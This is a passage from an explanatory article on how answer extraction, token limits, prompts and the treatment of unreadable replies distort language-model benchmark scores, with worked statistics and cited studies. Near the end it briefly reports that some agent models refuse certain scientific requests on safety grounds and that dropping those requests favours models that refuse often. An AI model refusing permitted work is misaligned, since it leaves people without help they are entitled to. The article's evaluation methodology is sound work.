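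This subtraction combines scores from two different evaluations. If the better evaluation had also raised the scores after training by 15 points, the original gains would be unchanged. That seems unlikely for the last row, since its score of 78.2 per cent is within the range of 76.5 to 79.4 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for three other models trained from the same base. For the other rows, nobody can tell without the trained models or their outputs, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish both.

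#### The researchers' replies

In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team replied that its results held under several prompts. It also found that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent compared with Qwen's default prompt, and that this text did better than the prompt from *A Sober Look*.

The reply defends the finding that odd rewards can help, but it also supports the critics' main point. If a nonsense prompt can raise the score about as much as training with random rewards does, the increase is poor evidence that training created a new ability. The "correct" baseline is also harder to define because the model's score depends so heavily on the prompt.

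Another disputed result comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7 per cent for the same model before this training, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

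Wang and colleagues themselves accept that much of the improvement comes from correcting the format, including when the training set is large. When they rewarded only the format, the model gained about 29 points on MATH-500 and about 11 on average over six mathematics tests. The full method, with a good training problem, gained 37.6 and 18.1 points, or roughly 7 to 9 more.

### Separating better format from better answers

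Training a model with a reward for format can change its solutions as well as move its answers into a box. Some of the new solutions may be better, for instance because the model now finishes within the token limit. Re-scoring existing solutions avoids this problem because it leaves their text unchanged.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, took the outputs of base models and their RLVR-trained versions and scored each set twice. The first score came from extractors copied from public evaluation code, several of which look only or first in the answer box. The second came from one fixed extractor that also accepts answers stated in the text. The calculation is

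format gain = (gain with the public extractor) − (gain with the fixed extractor)

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, training appeared to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 30.6 points when scored with an extractor that reads only boxed answers. With the corrected extractor, the gain was 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points, 68 per cent of the reported gain, came from the change in answer format. In one example, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model ended with a boxed B, but the first extractor counted only the boxed answer as correct.

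Lyu pooled 46 such comparisons, using four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82 per cent of the original gain was format gain. When language models read a sample of the replies in place of the fixed extractor, the share was 77 per cent. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered the share only from 86 to 79 per cent, because the trained models still followed the request more often.

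Lyu ran the models with new prompts and applied some extractors to tests for which their developers don't use them, so the 82 per cent figure is not a correction to published scores. The figure also varies with the kind of test. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed at least 96 per cent of their readable answers, so the format gain was close to zero. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, almost none of the gain was format gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked and the trained model rarely did so without being asked.

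*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did find a large format effect on MATH-500. A short period of training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points but lenient accuracy by only 3. Strict accuracy required particular tags, which the base model had not yet learned to use. The two results are consistent if format gain depends on how well the base model already follows the required format, whatever the subject.

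Reinforcement learning clearly changes some of a model's reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) let a base model write its own responses but replaced a small number of its tokens with the trained model's choices, which kept most of the accuracy gain from training. In one example, the base model missed an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model and the base model with replaced tokens both checked for it and got the right answer. No extractor could have recovered that answer from the base model's original response.

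A fair test of a training method therefore needs a baseline model that has room to finish its answer and a scoring script that extracts the answer correctly. *What Broke & Why* gives a small example. A 512-token limit cut off Qwen3's thinking before the boxed answer, and a fallback rule picked up an intermediate number instead, so the model looked broken. After the researchers raised the limit, accepted only boxed answers and used the same script for both versions, the trained model scored 90.5 per cent and the base model 89.5 per cent. They treated the one-point difference as noise.

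## Finding out whether a wrong score was a reasoning failure

A percentage looks the same whether the model failed to solve the problems or the test failed to read its solutions. An evaluator who has the model's outputs can usually tell which happened. It makes sense to work in this order, because the early steps are cheap and show which of the later ones are worth running:

1. Store the complete text of every reply, with its stop reason.
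2. Sort the replies that the software marked wrong by how they ended and what they contain.
3. Re-score the stored text under other extraction rules.
4. Re-generate with one setting changed, if the sorting points to a stop sequence, a token limit or a prompt template.
5. Read a random sample by hand, including replies that the software marked right.

### What to store

The evaluator should store exactly what the model produced, before any software strips the reasoning block or the formatting. The evaluator also needs the full prompt, the generation settings, the extracted answer and the verdict. For commercial models, Berriche and colleagues also record the model's identifier and the time of the run, because a provider can change the model without changing its name.

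Error messages are a poor substitute for reading the model's output. *templar* (2026), a study of models that write templates for radiology reports, examined 409 outputs that should have contained valid JSON. Of these, 115 failed to parse, mostly because the text broke off early. In other cases the model abandoned one JSON object in the middle of a string and started another. The parser reported this as an invalid control character, so the error log alone would have misled someone looking for the cause.

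Stop reasons can reveal a limit that the evaluator never set. In the same study, several Doubao Seed models received requests without a token limit. Four still stopped for length after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens and left incomplete JSON, presumably because the provider had applied its own limit.

An evaluator who has the text and the stop reasons can report replies that reached the limit separately from those the extractor could not read. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in models that grade other models' answers, does this for seven judges. For every judge, over half of the extraction failures were either scores written in words or replies that reached the limit before giving a score. A better extractor might recover the scores written in words, but recovering scores from the replies that were cut off would require a higher limit.

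### Sorting the replies marked wrong

Each reply marked wrong goes into one of four groups:

| Group | How to recognise it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| cut off | a token limit or stop sequence ended the reply before a final answer | re-generate with that setting changed |
| finished and correct, but misread | the text states the right answer | correct the extractor and re-score |
| finished without an answer | the model ended the reply without settling on anything | read the replies and try another prompt |
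| finished and wrong | the model settled on a wrong answer | check the reference answer |

If a reply already contained its final answer when the limit cut it off, but the extractor missed that answer, the reply belongs with the misread ones.

Replies without an answer can have different causes. On CyberMetric, the misleading placeholder in the prompt led Foundation-Sec to return nothing for 490 of 500 questions. In other cases the cause is the model's training. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) trained a small Llama model on 200,000 examples of two logic tasks, translating sentences into formulas and constructing counterexamples. They then tested it on a third task, choosing which of six conclusions follows from some premises. Its accuracy on this task fell from 36.7 to 21.3 per cent.

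Sorting the replies suggested that the score fell mainly because the trained model often failed to choose an answer. The share of replies that settled on a choice fell from 97.3 to 61.0 per cent, while accuracy among those replies fell only from 37.7 to 35.0 per cent. The trained model often reprinted the six conclusions or wrote endless numbered steps in the style of its training tasks. This doesn't prove that its judgement was unharmed, because the questions it still answered may have been the easier ones.

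Sorting the failures can also show that the model, rather than the pipeline, was at fault. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a trained model whose programs were valid only 33.10 per cent of the time, compared with 99.60 per cent for its base model. Truncation did not explain the failures, although the invalid programs were longer, with a median of 298 characters against 181. A length limit typically leaves brackets unclosed, but 35,562 of the 36,051 failures had an extra closing bracket, and only one looked cut off. The extraction rule did not explain them either, since accepting any valid code block in the reply, instead of only the last one, raised the valid share to just 33.12 per cent.

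An evaluator should check that the reference answer is right before counting a finished reply marked wrong as a reasoning failure. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and were marked wrong. An automated check of 998 of these questions against authoritative sources found 238 wrong references. One question asked for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. Most models correctly answered 52 bytes, but the reference was 60. In 653 cases the reference was right and the models were wrong, so agreement between models is a reason to check the reference answer but not enough to change it.

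A model can also reason correctly and then report a different answer. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about changing systems, classifies this error separately, as Answer Emission. Such a reply still counts as a reasoning failure by the definition used so far, because the model finished and the software read its answer correctly. But it is worth recording separately because the error came in the last step.

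### Re-scoring stored text

Re-scoring applies a second extractor, e₂, to the text that the first, e₁, has already graded. The change in score is

ΔS = (1/N) × Σᵢ ([e₂(yᵢ) = rᵢ] − [e₁(yᵢ) = rᵢ])

Both terms use the same replies yᵢ and references rᵢ, so the whole difference comes from the extractor. Anyone with the same files and code can reproduce the difference exactly.

The calculation doesn't show which extractor is better, because some of the new matches with the reference answers that raise a score may be false. The evaluator should therefore read the replies whose verdict changed, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If there are too many to read, a random sample is enough.

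This method can test only the later stages of the pipeline. Berriche and colleagues could study five of their 15 failure modes mainly by re-scoring but had to generate new replies for four others, including all three that concerned stop sequences, token limits and decoding.

### Re-generating with one setting changed

To test whether a token limit caused a wrong score, the evaluator raises the limit and keeps the model, prompt, other settings and extractor the same. Stop sequences and templates can be tested the same way. If the evaluator changes two things at once, they can't tell which one caused any improvement.

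Rerunning the model with even one setting changed gives less clear evidence than re-scoring the old replies, because the new replies can differ for reasons unrelated to the setting. Random sampling picks different tokens each time. Greedy decoding can also diverge if a tiny numerical difference makes another token the most probable, which may change everything after it. A new prompt can alter the reasoning as well as the format of the answer.

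Changing the software that runs a model can change its score. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) measured how readily models choose an irreversibly harmful option under pressure, on a scale where 0 means never. Updating the software library, with nothing else changed, lowered one model's score by 0.054, from 0.250 to 0.196. The three trained versions they wanted to compare differed by 0.082 in total. Old and new settings should therefore be run on the same software, preferably at the same time.

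For token limits, the evaluator can avoid most of this problem by giving the model its own unfinished reply and letting it continue, so the text before the cut stays the same. Not every provider allows this. The evaluator can instead cut longer stored replies to the lower limit, as Gao and colleagues did.

#### How repeated sampling helps

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a particular question, whatever the setting. With one reply under each setting, the two verdicts will differ half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), and it will look as though the setting had changed the result. With K replies, the standard deviation of the average is

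√(p(1 − p)/K)

where p is the chance of a right answer. At p = 0.5 it falls from 0.5 with one reply to 0.125 with 16.

A second run under the old setting is useful for the same reason. If 20 of 200 verdicts change between two runs with identical settings, a new setting that changes 22 has probably had little effect.

Repetition cannot remove every kind of error. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, derive a bound on the error of an estimated score from M questions, K replies per question and L gradings per reply. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

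√(2 ln(6/δ)/M) + √(2 ln(6/δ)/(MK)) + √(2 ln(6/δ)/(MKL))

The three terms come from the choice of questions, the randomness of the replies and the randomness of the grader. With 200 questions and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.22. Sampling 16 replies per question instead of one cuts the second term from 0.22 to 0.055 but leaves the first unchanged. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually much smaller. More questions would reduce all three terms.

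A fixed extraction rule always gives the same response the same grade, so the third term is zero. That grade can still be consistently wrong, since, as Qian and He point out, repeated grading does not remove a grader's bias.

Identical results across repeated runs can also be misleading. In a separate test by Northen and Wang, 130 of 162 combinations of model and situation gave the same choice in every random sample. They warn that such a choice may be close to a tipping point, where a small numerical change in the software reverses every sample.

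### McNemar's test

After running the same questions under two settings, the evaluator has a pair of verdicts for each one. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions whose verdict changed. Let b be the number that were right only under the old setting and c the number that were right only under the new one. If the setting made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely. The test statistic is

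χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

If a higher token limit turns 12 wrong answers into right ones and 3 right answers into wrong ones, then χ² = (3 − 12)²/15 = 5.4 and the p-value is about 0.02. With so few changes, it is better to calculate the p-value exactly. Treating the changes as 15 tosses of a fair coin gives about 0.035.

That is a net gain of 9 answers on 200 questions, or 4.5 percentage points. If 40 answers had improved and 31 had got worse, the net gain would be the same, but χ² would be only 81/71 = 1.1, with a p-value of about 0.29, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

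The effect was much larger in the cybersecurity audit. The CyberMetric paper specifies random sampling, but its released code effectively uses greedy decoding. Primus-Merged scored 17.2 per cent under one setting and 57.2 per cent under the other, and 274 of the 500 verdicts changed. A net gain of 200 answers from 274 changes means that 237 went from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. This gives χ² = 200²/274 = 146, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. The 37 losses show that even a large net gain can hide changes in the opposite direction.

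The test requires re-running all the questions, or a random sample of them. If the evaluator re-runs only those marked wrong, no right answer can become wrong, so b is always zero and the result is meaningless. A small p-value also does not identify the cause. If the software changed along with the token limit, the test cannot separate their effects.

### Reading replies by hand

The person reading the sampled replies records the model's final answer and whether the model finished, ideally before seeing how the software scored the reply. The sample has to include replies the software marked right, because false matches can occur only among those.

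For *PLURAMATH*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) had people look for correct answers that the software had marked wrong. Their benchmark extends an existing mathematics test to 18 languages that such tests usually neglect, including Tatar and Upper Sorbian. The annotators read replies from five models, 12 per difficulty level in each language they covered, and recorded whether each answer marked wrong was essentially right. The table shows what share of gpt-oss-120b's "wrong" answers were essentially right.

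| Difficulty | Widely used languages | Neglected languages |
|---|---|---|
| low | 50% | 46% |
| medium | 33% | 21% |
| high | 14% | 6% |
| top | 9% | 8% |

For the other four models, the share was between 0 and 10 per cent at every level. In one case, gpt-oss-120b answered a Ukrainian question with "5 hours" in the answer box. The scorer required an exact match with the reference, which was 5, so it marked the answer wrong. On harder questions, the model made more real mistakes, and misread answers became a smaller part of the total.

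These percentages are based on few replies, especially at the low level, where a good model gets few questions wrong. The annotators also looked for misread answers only among those marked wrong, so this part of their check could raise a score but never lower it.

When the extractor found no final answer, they separately recorded whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked out that a house seller had made $70,000, then kept re-checking the result until it hit the limit of about 2,000 tokens. The annotators did not count this as a misread answer, which seems right because the model might still have changed its answer. Only a run with a higher token limit could show what it would have answered.

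#### How many replies to read

Rabern and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract answers, then checked 100 of its extractions, from both correct and incorrect replies, and report an accuracy of 98 to 99 per cent. But GPT-4o did the first round of checking itself and flagged five cases. A person then reviewed those five and ten of the other 95. Of these 15, one was a clear error, in which the extractor missed a correction the tested model made partway through its reply, and another was ambiguous.

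Ten error-free replies are weak evidence about 95. If a random sample of n replies contains no errors, the true error rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95 per cent confidence. For n = 10 this is 26 per cent, and for n = 100 it is 3 per cent. The extractor may well be as accurate as reported, but this conclusion depends mostly on GPT-4o's judgement of its own work.

### A worked example with 200 questions

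In this invented example, a model answers 200 word problems and the software marks 120 replies right, a score of 60 per cent. The evaluator reads all 200 replies and sorts the 80 marked wrong:

- 20 state the right answer, but the extractor misread them.
- 30 reached the token limit before giving an answer.
- 30 finished with a wrong answer.

None finished without an answer. Among the 120 marked right, the evaluator finds 3 in which the model's answer was wrong but the extractor happened to pick up the correct number from elsewhere in the text.

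The evaluator then runs the 30 cut-off questions again with a higher limit. This time the model gets 22 right and finishes the other 8 with wrong answers. The correction proceeds as follows:

| Step | Right answers | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| original verdicts | 120 | 60.0% | the extractor reads every reply correctly |
| subtract 3 false matches | 117 | 58.5% | the reader identifies the model's actual answer, and the references are right |
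| add 20 misread answers | 137 | 68.5% | the same |
| add 22 answers from the new run | 159 | 79.5% | the new replies show what the old ones would have become |

The score of 68.5 per cent comes entirely from stored text, so a second reader can check it. The remaining 11 points depend on new text and are less certain. The model retried the 30 questions it had not finished but not the 137 it had answered correctly, so chance could raise the score but not lower it, and some of the 22 successes may be luck. Continuing the 30 stored replies would reduce this problem, and rerunning all 200 questions under the higher limit would remove the one-sided selection.

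The final step also assumes that the higher limit is a fair condition. Someone who plans to use the model under the old limit would care more about the 68.5 per cent.

After the corrections, 41 of the 200 answers are still wrong: the 30 that finished wrong, the 8 from the new run and the 3 false matches. The estimated rate of reasoning failures is therefore 20.5 per cent, about half the rate inferred from the original score. With only 200 questions, the estimated accuracy of 79.5 per cent also has a sampling error of roughly 5.6 points either way.

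Reading fewer replies would save time but add uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator read 40 of the 120 replies marked right and found one false match. Scaling up would again give an estimate of 3 false matches, but the 95 per cent range would run from 1 to about 16. The final score could then fall anywhere between 73 and 80.5 per cent, before allowing for other sources of error.

### A separate call to extract the answer

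If a large share of the replies are unreadable, changing how the test collects answers may be better than repairing replies one by one. Northen and Wang reported such a change in October 2026. In their scenarios, models had to choose an option within 16 tokens. Two reasoning models were still reasoning when they reached the limit, so about 95 per cent of their replies contained no readable choice.

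Comparing the probabilities of the options instead helped only partly. On the worst-affected models, it produced a usable answer for 1 to 31 per cent of the items.

They then let each model reason freely and used a second call to extract its choice, with the output restricted to a fixed JSON schema. If the extraction failed, the software sent one follow-up question. It recorded which method produced each answer. The share of readable replies rose to between 96 and 100 per cent for every affected model.

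The study shows that the replies became readable, but this doesn't quite show that the software read them correctly. The scenarios concern decisions about the environment, not mathematics. For models that had no trouble with the short limit, the old and new scores agreed to within about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. A gap of that size is small enough that the scores can still sort models into broad groups, but it is larger than some of the differences the study discusses.

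The method also failed for some newer models. In a survey of 11 models with downloadable weights, three gave a readable choice on only 45, 35 and 25 per cent of the items, and Northen and Wang withheld those models' scores. They concluded that the models had not committed to an answer, because the provider had returned no errors. However, the procedure had a budget of 800 tokens, and a reply cut off at a token limit does not produce an error either. The stop reasons would show whether the replies were cut off.

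An evaluator who adapts this method to a reasoning test should include "no answer" among the outputs the schema allows. Otherwise the schema forces the second call to return an answer even when the model did not give one.

### Testing the pipeline with known answers

Some faults are easiest to find before any model takes the test. The evaluator writes replies whose correct verdict is already known and feeds them to the grader. For the notebook problem, with its answer of 12.5, a small set might look like this:

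| Prepared reply | Verdict it should get |
|---|---|
| 12.5, $12.50, 25/2 or a boxed 12.50 | right |
| the right answer, then a check that ends in 11.00 | right |
| 11.00 as the answer, then a remark that mentions 12.50 | wrong |
| "It is either 11.00 or 12.50" | no single answer |
| an empty reply, or an error message from the provider | unreadable |

The test in the last row would have exposed the fault in SecEval, where the software searched error messages for answer letters. Stop sequences need a similar test. If a benchmark comes with written solutions, you can search them to see whether a proposed stop sequence appears before the answer in any of them. A colon or a full stop would fail this test on most word problems.

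A larger test replaces the model with a short program whose behaviour is known. Northen and Wang ran their evaluation on scripted players, including one that always made the best choice and one that refused everything. In a mathematics test, a program that always returns the reference answer in an ordinary sentence should score 100 per cent, and a lower score means the pipeline has a fault.

An evaluator can look for false matches by shuffling the reference answers and grading each stored reply against the answer to a different question. On problems with varied numerical answers, the score should fall almost to zero. If a reply still earns a point, either the two questions happen to have the same answer or the extractor is accepting numbers it should ignore.

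### Repairs made only where a score disappoints

This procedure can bias scores upward, because people investigate scores that look too low and fix the faults they find, but don't investigate scores that are too high. In the worked example, an evaluator who had checked only the 80 replies marked wrong would have missed the three false matches and reported 81 per cent instead of 79.5.

The bias is worse in comparisons between models, as *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) illustrates. The researchers tested whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on fresh rewrites, which could mean that the questions were in the training data. Before testing any model on the questions, they registered their settings, including a limit of 320 tokens for GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B reached that limit on 29.8 per cent of the questions and used the expected answer phrase on only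 8.8 per cent, because it tended to put its answers in boxes.

Before re-running anything, they logged an amendment. It raised the limit to 768 tokens, let the extractor accept boxed answers, and committed them to reporting the new result beside the original, "never instead of it". This amendment covered only the two Qwen models, and a second extended the change to the other three. The table gives the scores on the published questions.

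| Model | Original settings | Amended settings | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 93.0% | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5% | 69.5% | 22.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 72.0% | 86.5% | 14.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 82.0% | 87.5% | 5.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 47.5% | 48.5% | 1.0 |

Under the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B scored one point below OLMo-2-7B. The first amendment changed the settings only for Qwen, whose score looked more suspicious, and put it 21 points ahead. When both models used the amended settings, Qwen led by 6.5 points, so correcting only its score would have made its lead look about three times as large.

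The amendments changed the limit and the extractor together, so the 22 points can't be credited to the longer limit alone. Re-scoring the original 320-token replies with the new extractor would separate the two effects. The study's main conclusion didn't depend on the amendments. The short limit had lowered scores about equally on published and rewritten questions, and neither the original nor the amended results showed a clear advantage for the published wording.

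Scores that look good can be just as wrong as disappointing ones. Under the 16-token limit, two of the models that Northen and Wang tested scored a perfect 0.00, meaning they never chose the harmful option. When the models could finish reasoning, they scored 0.173 and 0.136. An evaluator who investigated only disappointing scores would have missed both errors.

The best protection is to decide on repairs before looking at accuracy. Stop reasons and the share of unreadable replies are enough to show that a limit is too low or an extractor is failing, and software can report this information without revealing the scores. The evaluator then applies the repair to every model and publishes the scores from before and after.

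It also helps to decide in advance what will make the repairs complete and how to count any replies that are still unreadable. Opoku and Banahene called a re-run adequate if at most 1 per cent of its replies reached the new limit. SmolLM2-1.7B still reached it on 2 per cent, so they labelled that repair partial.

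## Which score to report when some answers cannot be read

After every repair, some replies may still contain nothing the extractor can grade. The evaluator then has to count them as wrong or leave them out. One set of 1,000 replies scored 0.2 per cent when they were counted as wrong and 100 per cent when they were left out.

### Two denominators and a range

Suppose a test has n questions, the extractor reads k answers as correct, and u replies are unreadable. The evaluator can report any of these:

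| Treatment of unreadable answers | Score |
|---|---|
| count them as wrong | k/n |
| leave them out | k/(n − u) |
| give a range | from k/n to (k + u)/n |

The lowest possible score counts every unreadable reply as wrong, and the highest counts every one as right. The gap between them is u/n, the share of replies that are unreadable, so if that share is 5 per cent, a three-point lead over another model may not be real.

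The range is valid only if the extractor read the other answers correctly. In the worked example with 200 questions, the software marked 120 replies right, and 30 ran out of tokens before giving an answer. If those 30 count as unreadable, the range is 60 to 75 per cent. The repaired score of 79.5 per cent is outside that range because the extractor had also misread 20 correct answers and accepted 3 wrong ones. After correcting those errors, k is 137 and the range is 68.5 to 83.5 per cent.

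### Two readable answers out of 1,000

One task in CTI-Bench, the threat-analysis benchmark, describes a software vulnerability and asks for the code of the underlying weakness type, such as CWE-79. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies contained such a code, and both were correct. Most of the others contained text but no code. In one, the model repeated the number 262594 over and over.

The benchmark's released software leaves out unreadable answers. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct, so the software gave it a score of 100 per cent. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2 per cent, so the share of correct answers could be anywhere from 0.2 to 100 per cent. When Berriche and colleagues reran the model under their common pipeline, it scored 70.9 per cent.

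Two answers would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample. A model that solves only 22 per cent of such questions would get both right about one time in 20 (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

Using different denominators also distorts comparisons between tests. Gemma-4 scored 100 per cent at identifying weaknesses but only 9.5 per cent on SecEval, which divides by all questions. When both scores are divided by all questions, the score for identifying weaknesses falls to 0.2 per cent, below the SecEval score. It is still lower after the repairs, at 70.9 per cent against 78.3. Only one of the eight benchmarks in the audit, MMLU-CS, documented its denominator.

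Some tests give partial credit, and there the evaluator also has to decide how wrong an unreadable answer is. In AthenaBench, models rate the severity of vulnerabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is

100 × max(0, 1 − d/7.7)

where d is the average distance from the correct rating. The released software leaves unreadable ratings out of d, which gave Gemma-4 85.4 per cent. When the auditors assigned those ratings the largest possible distance, 10, the score fell to 0. The median drop across models was 55.9 points.

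This penalty is so harsh that a model with 77 per cent unreadable ratings scores zero even if all its other ratings are perfect, because 10 is larger than 7.7. Gemma-4 scored 87.8 per cent under the common pipeline, and in this case leaving out the unreadable ratings came much closer to that score than penalising them did.

### Why unreadable answers are rarely a random sample

Leaving out unreadable answers would do little harm if they were spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Let h be the unreadable share, a the model's accuracy on the questions with readable answers, and b the accuracy it would have had on the others. The true score is (1 − h) × a + h × b, so the two treatments have these errors:

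- Leaving the answers out makes the score too high by h × (a − b).
- Counting them as wrong makes it too low by h × b.

The first error is zero only if the model would have done equally well on the questions with readable answers and the questions with unreadable ones. It would probably have done worse on the latter, because harder problems need longer solutions, which give the model more chances to run out of tokens or depart from the required format.

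In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) measured the share of unreadable replies from three small Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. The prompt asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags, and a reply without them counted as unreadable. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the unreadable share was between 3.3 and 8.1 per cent on levels 1 to 4 and 18.1 per cent on level 5. For the 0.5-billion model, it rose from 12.9 per cent on level 1 to 20.2 per cent on level 5. The 3-billion model had a lower share, but it still reached 13.3 per cent on level 5.

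Training strongly discouraged unreadable answers, subtracting 6 points of reward for each, compared with at most 2.3 for a readable wrong answer. On level 5 the two larger models wrote almost 400 tokens on average, and the limit was 768. Yadav and colleagues report that the models often got lost in their reasoning or ran into the limit, but do not say how often each happened. The models might therefore have solved some of these problems with a higher limit.

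An invented test shows how much this can matter. It has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. The model gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones right when its answers are readable, so its true score is 60 per cent.

| Questions | Unreadable | Readable | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 10 | 90 | 81 |
| 100 hard | 40 | 60 | 18 |
| all 200 | 50 | 150 | 99 |

Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 99/200, or 49.5 per cent. Leaving them out gives 99/150, or 66 per cent. This is higher than the 60 per cent of questions the model actually solves, because hard questions make up only 40 per cent of the readable answers but half of the test. A second model that solves 64 per cent of the questions and always follows the format would therefore score two points lower than the first, despite solving more questions.

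If the evaluator knows how hard each question is, they can recover the true score by scoring the two groups separately and averaging the results: (90 + 30)/2 = 60. This works only if the unreadable answers are random within each group, which may well not be the case, because the hardest questions in the hard group probably need the longest solutions.

### Which treatment came closer in the audit

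By the formulas above, leaving out unreadable answers distorts the score less whenever b is more than half of a. This is likely when a fault in the pipeline makes answers unreadable regardless of how hard the question is.

The cybersecurity audit provides a rough test. Berriche and colleagues list 19 model-task pairs for which the two treatments differ by more than five points, along with the scores under the common pipeline. The table compares six of these pairs. All figures are percentages, and the highest possible score is the upper end of the range.

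| Model and task | Readable | Count as wrong | Leave out | Highest possible | Common pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench weaknesses | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.9 |
| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE weaknesses | 9.4 | 9.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Llama-3.3, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 37.4 | 24.7 | 66.1 | 87.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-4, SECURE attacks | 1.1 | 0.7 | 58.3 | 99.5 | 92.3 |
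| Primus-Merged, SECURE true or false | 75.5 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 68.2 | 82.2 |
| Foundation-Sec, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 84.5 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 43.3 | 56.4 |

In all 19 pairs, leaving out the unreadable answers gave a score closer to the one under the common pipeline than counting them as wrong did. For 12 of the pairs, the score without them was within seven points of the common pipeline's. For Llama-3.3, leaving them out matched the common pipeline's score almost exactly, while counting them as wrong gave a score 41 points too low.

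In the other seven pairs, leaving out unreadable answers gave scores that were off by more than 20 points, and six of the seven were too low. Selection of easy questions cannot explain the low scores, because it would have raised them. The faults that made most answers unreadable had probably also spoiled some of the readable ones. After the pipeline changed, Primus-Merged and Foundation-Sec scored above their previous highest possible figure, which could happen because the new prompts produced new replies.

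The comparison covers only models with serious faults on these tasks, so it doesn't justify leaving out unreadable answers in general. A small model that loses track of its reasoning on hard mathematics is different, because it would probably have got most of those problems wrong.

### A benchmark that leaves them out

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as sorting a list or finding an average. Their extractor tries several rules in order, starting with an answer box. They report that it succeeded on 98.7 per cent of a hand-checked sample of 500 replies. It failed on replies that gave contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens, or repeated a character endlessly.

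The researchers justify leaving unreadable replies out of the accuracy calculation by describing these as "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations." But that seems to be a reason to include them. A model that contradicts itself or never stops repeating a character has failed to answer, and leaving the reply out hides that failure. Exclusion is easier to justify when the extractor is at fault, which may be true of some of the buried answers.

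It is also unclear which rule produced the published scores. The pseudocode in the same paper includes every reply in the total, so replies in which the extractor found no answer count as wrong. With about 1 per cent of replies affected, the difference would usually be small, but it could be larger for a model that often fails to stop.

### Whether a formatting failure is the model's failure

#### Reasons to count it

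The prompt told the model how to answer, and following instructions is part of what people want from a model. A program that expects a number or JSON cannot use a correct solution written in another format.

Leaving out unreadable answers also rewards a model for not answering. A developer could raise the score by training the model to give a readable answer only when it is nearly certain. A model that gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions would score 100 per cent if both were correct.

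Cut-off replies raise the same problem. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 requests that scientists had sent to an online research service. The models worked as agents with web access and other tools, and three language models graded the results from 0 to 10. Of the 1,602 runs, 258 were cut short. These averaged 2.18, compared with 6.73 for the rest, and none was judged fully successful by a majority of the graders.

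The cut-offs affected 64.6 per cent of the runs by Nemotron 3 Ultra and 52.8 per cent of those by Muse Spark 1.2, both among the three lowest-ranked models, but no more than 3.9 per cent of the runs by any of the top four. Brueckner and colleagues therefore argue against filtering out the cut-off runs, because doing so would raise the scores of the weakest systems.

Muse Spark used up its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, much faster than Gemini 3.6 Flash, often through repeated and failed tool calls. Both models had windows of 1,048,576 tokens, but Gemini never had a run cut short, so a small window does not explain the pattern. The fault is in how Muse Spark works, and a scientist using it would have the same problem.

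The argument is weaker when the evaluator sets the limit. If a model needs 600 tokens to solve a mathematics problem and the test stops it at 256, the limit caused the failure to answer.

Brueckner and colleagues started with 200 requests and dropped 22 that did not run to completion under all nine models, since some models refuse certain requests on safety grounds. This scores every model on the same requests, but it favours models that refuse often, because those refusals no longer lower their scores.

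#### Reasons not to count it

If evaluators present a test as a measure of reasoning or knowledge, readers will take a low score as evidence that the model lacks that ability. Since none of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks set out to test formatting, Berriche and colleagues graded each answer on its meaning, regardless of layout. They added that a benchmark that does test formatting would need a different rule. The EuroLLM team took a similar view when it switched to language-model judges.

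The instructions can also cause such failures, as CyberMetric's misleading placeholder did. Counting these failures against the model makes its score depend on the quality of the prompt.

#### Sorting failures by cause

Much of the disagreement disappears when the evaluator looks at why each reply was unreadable:

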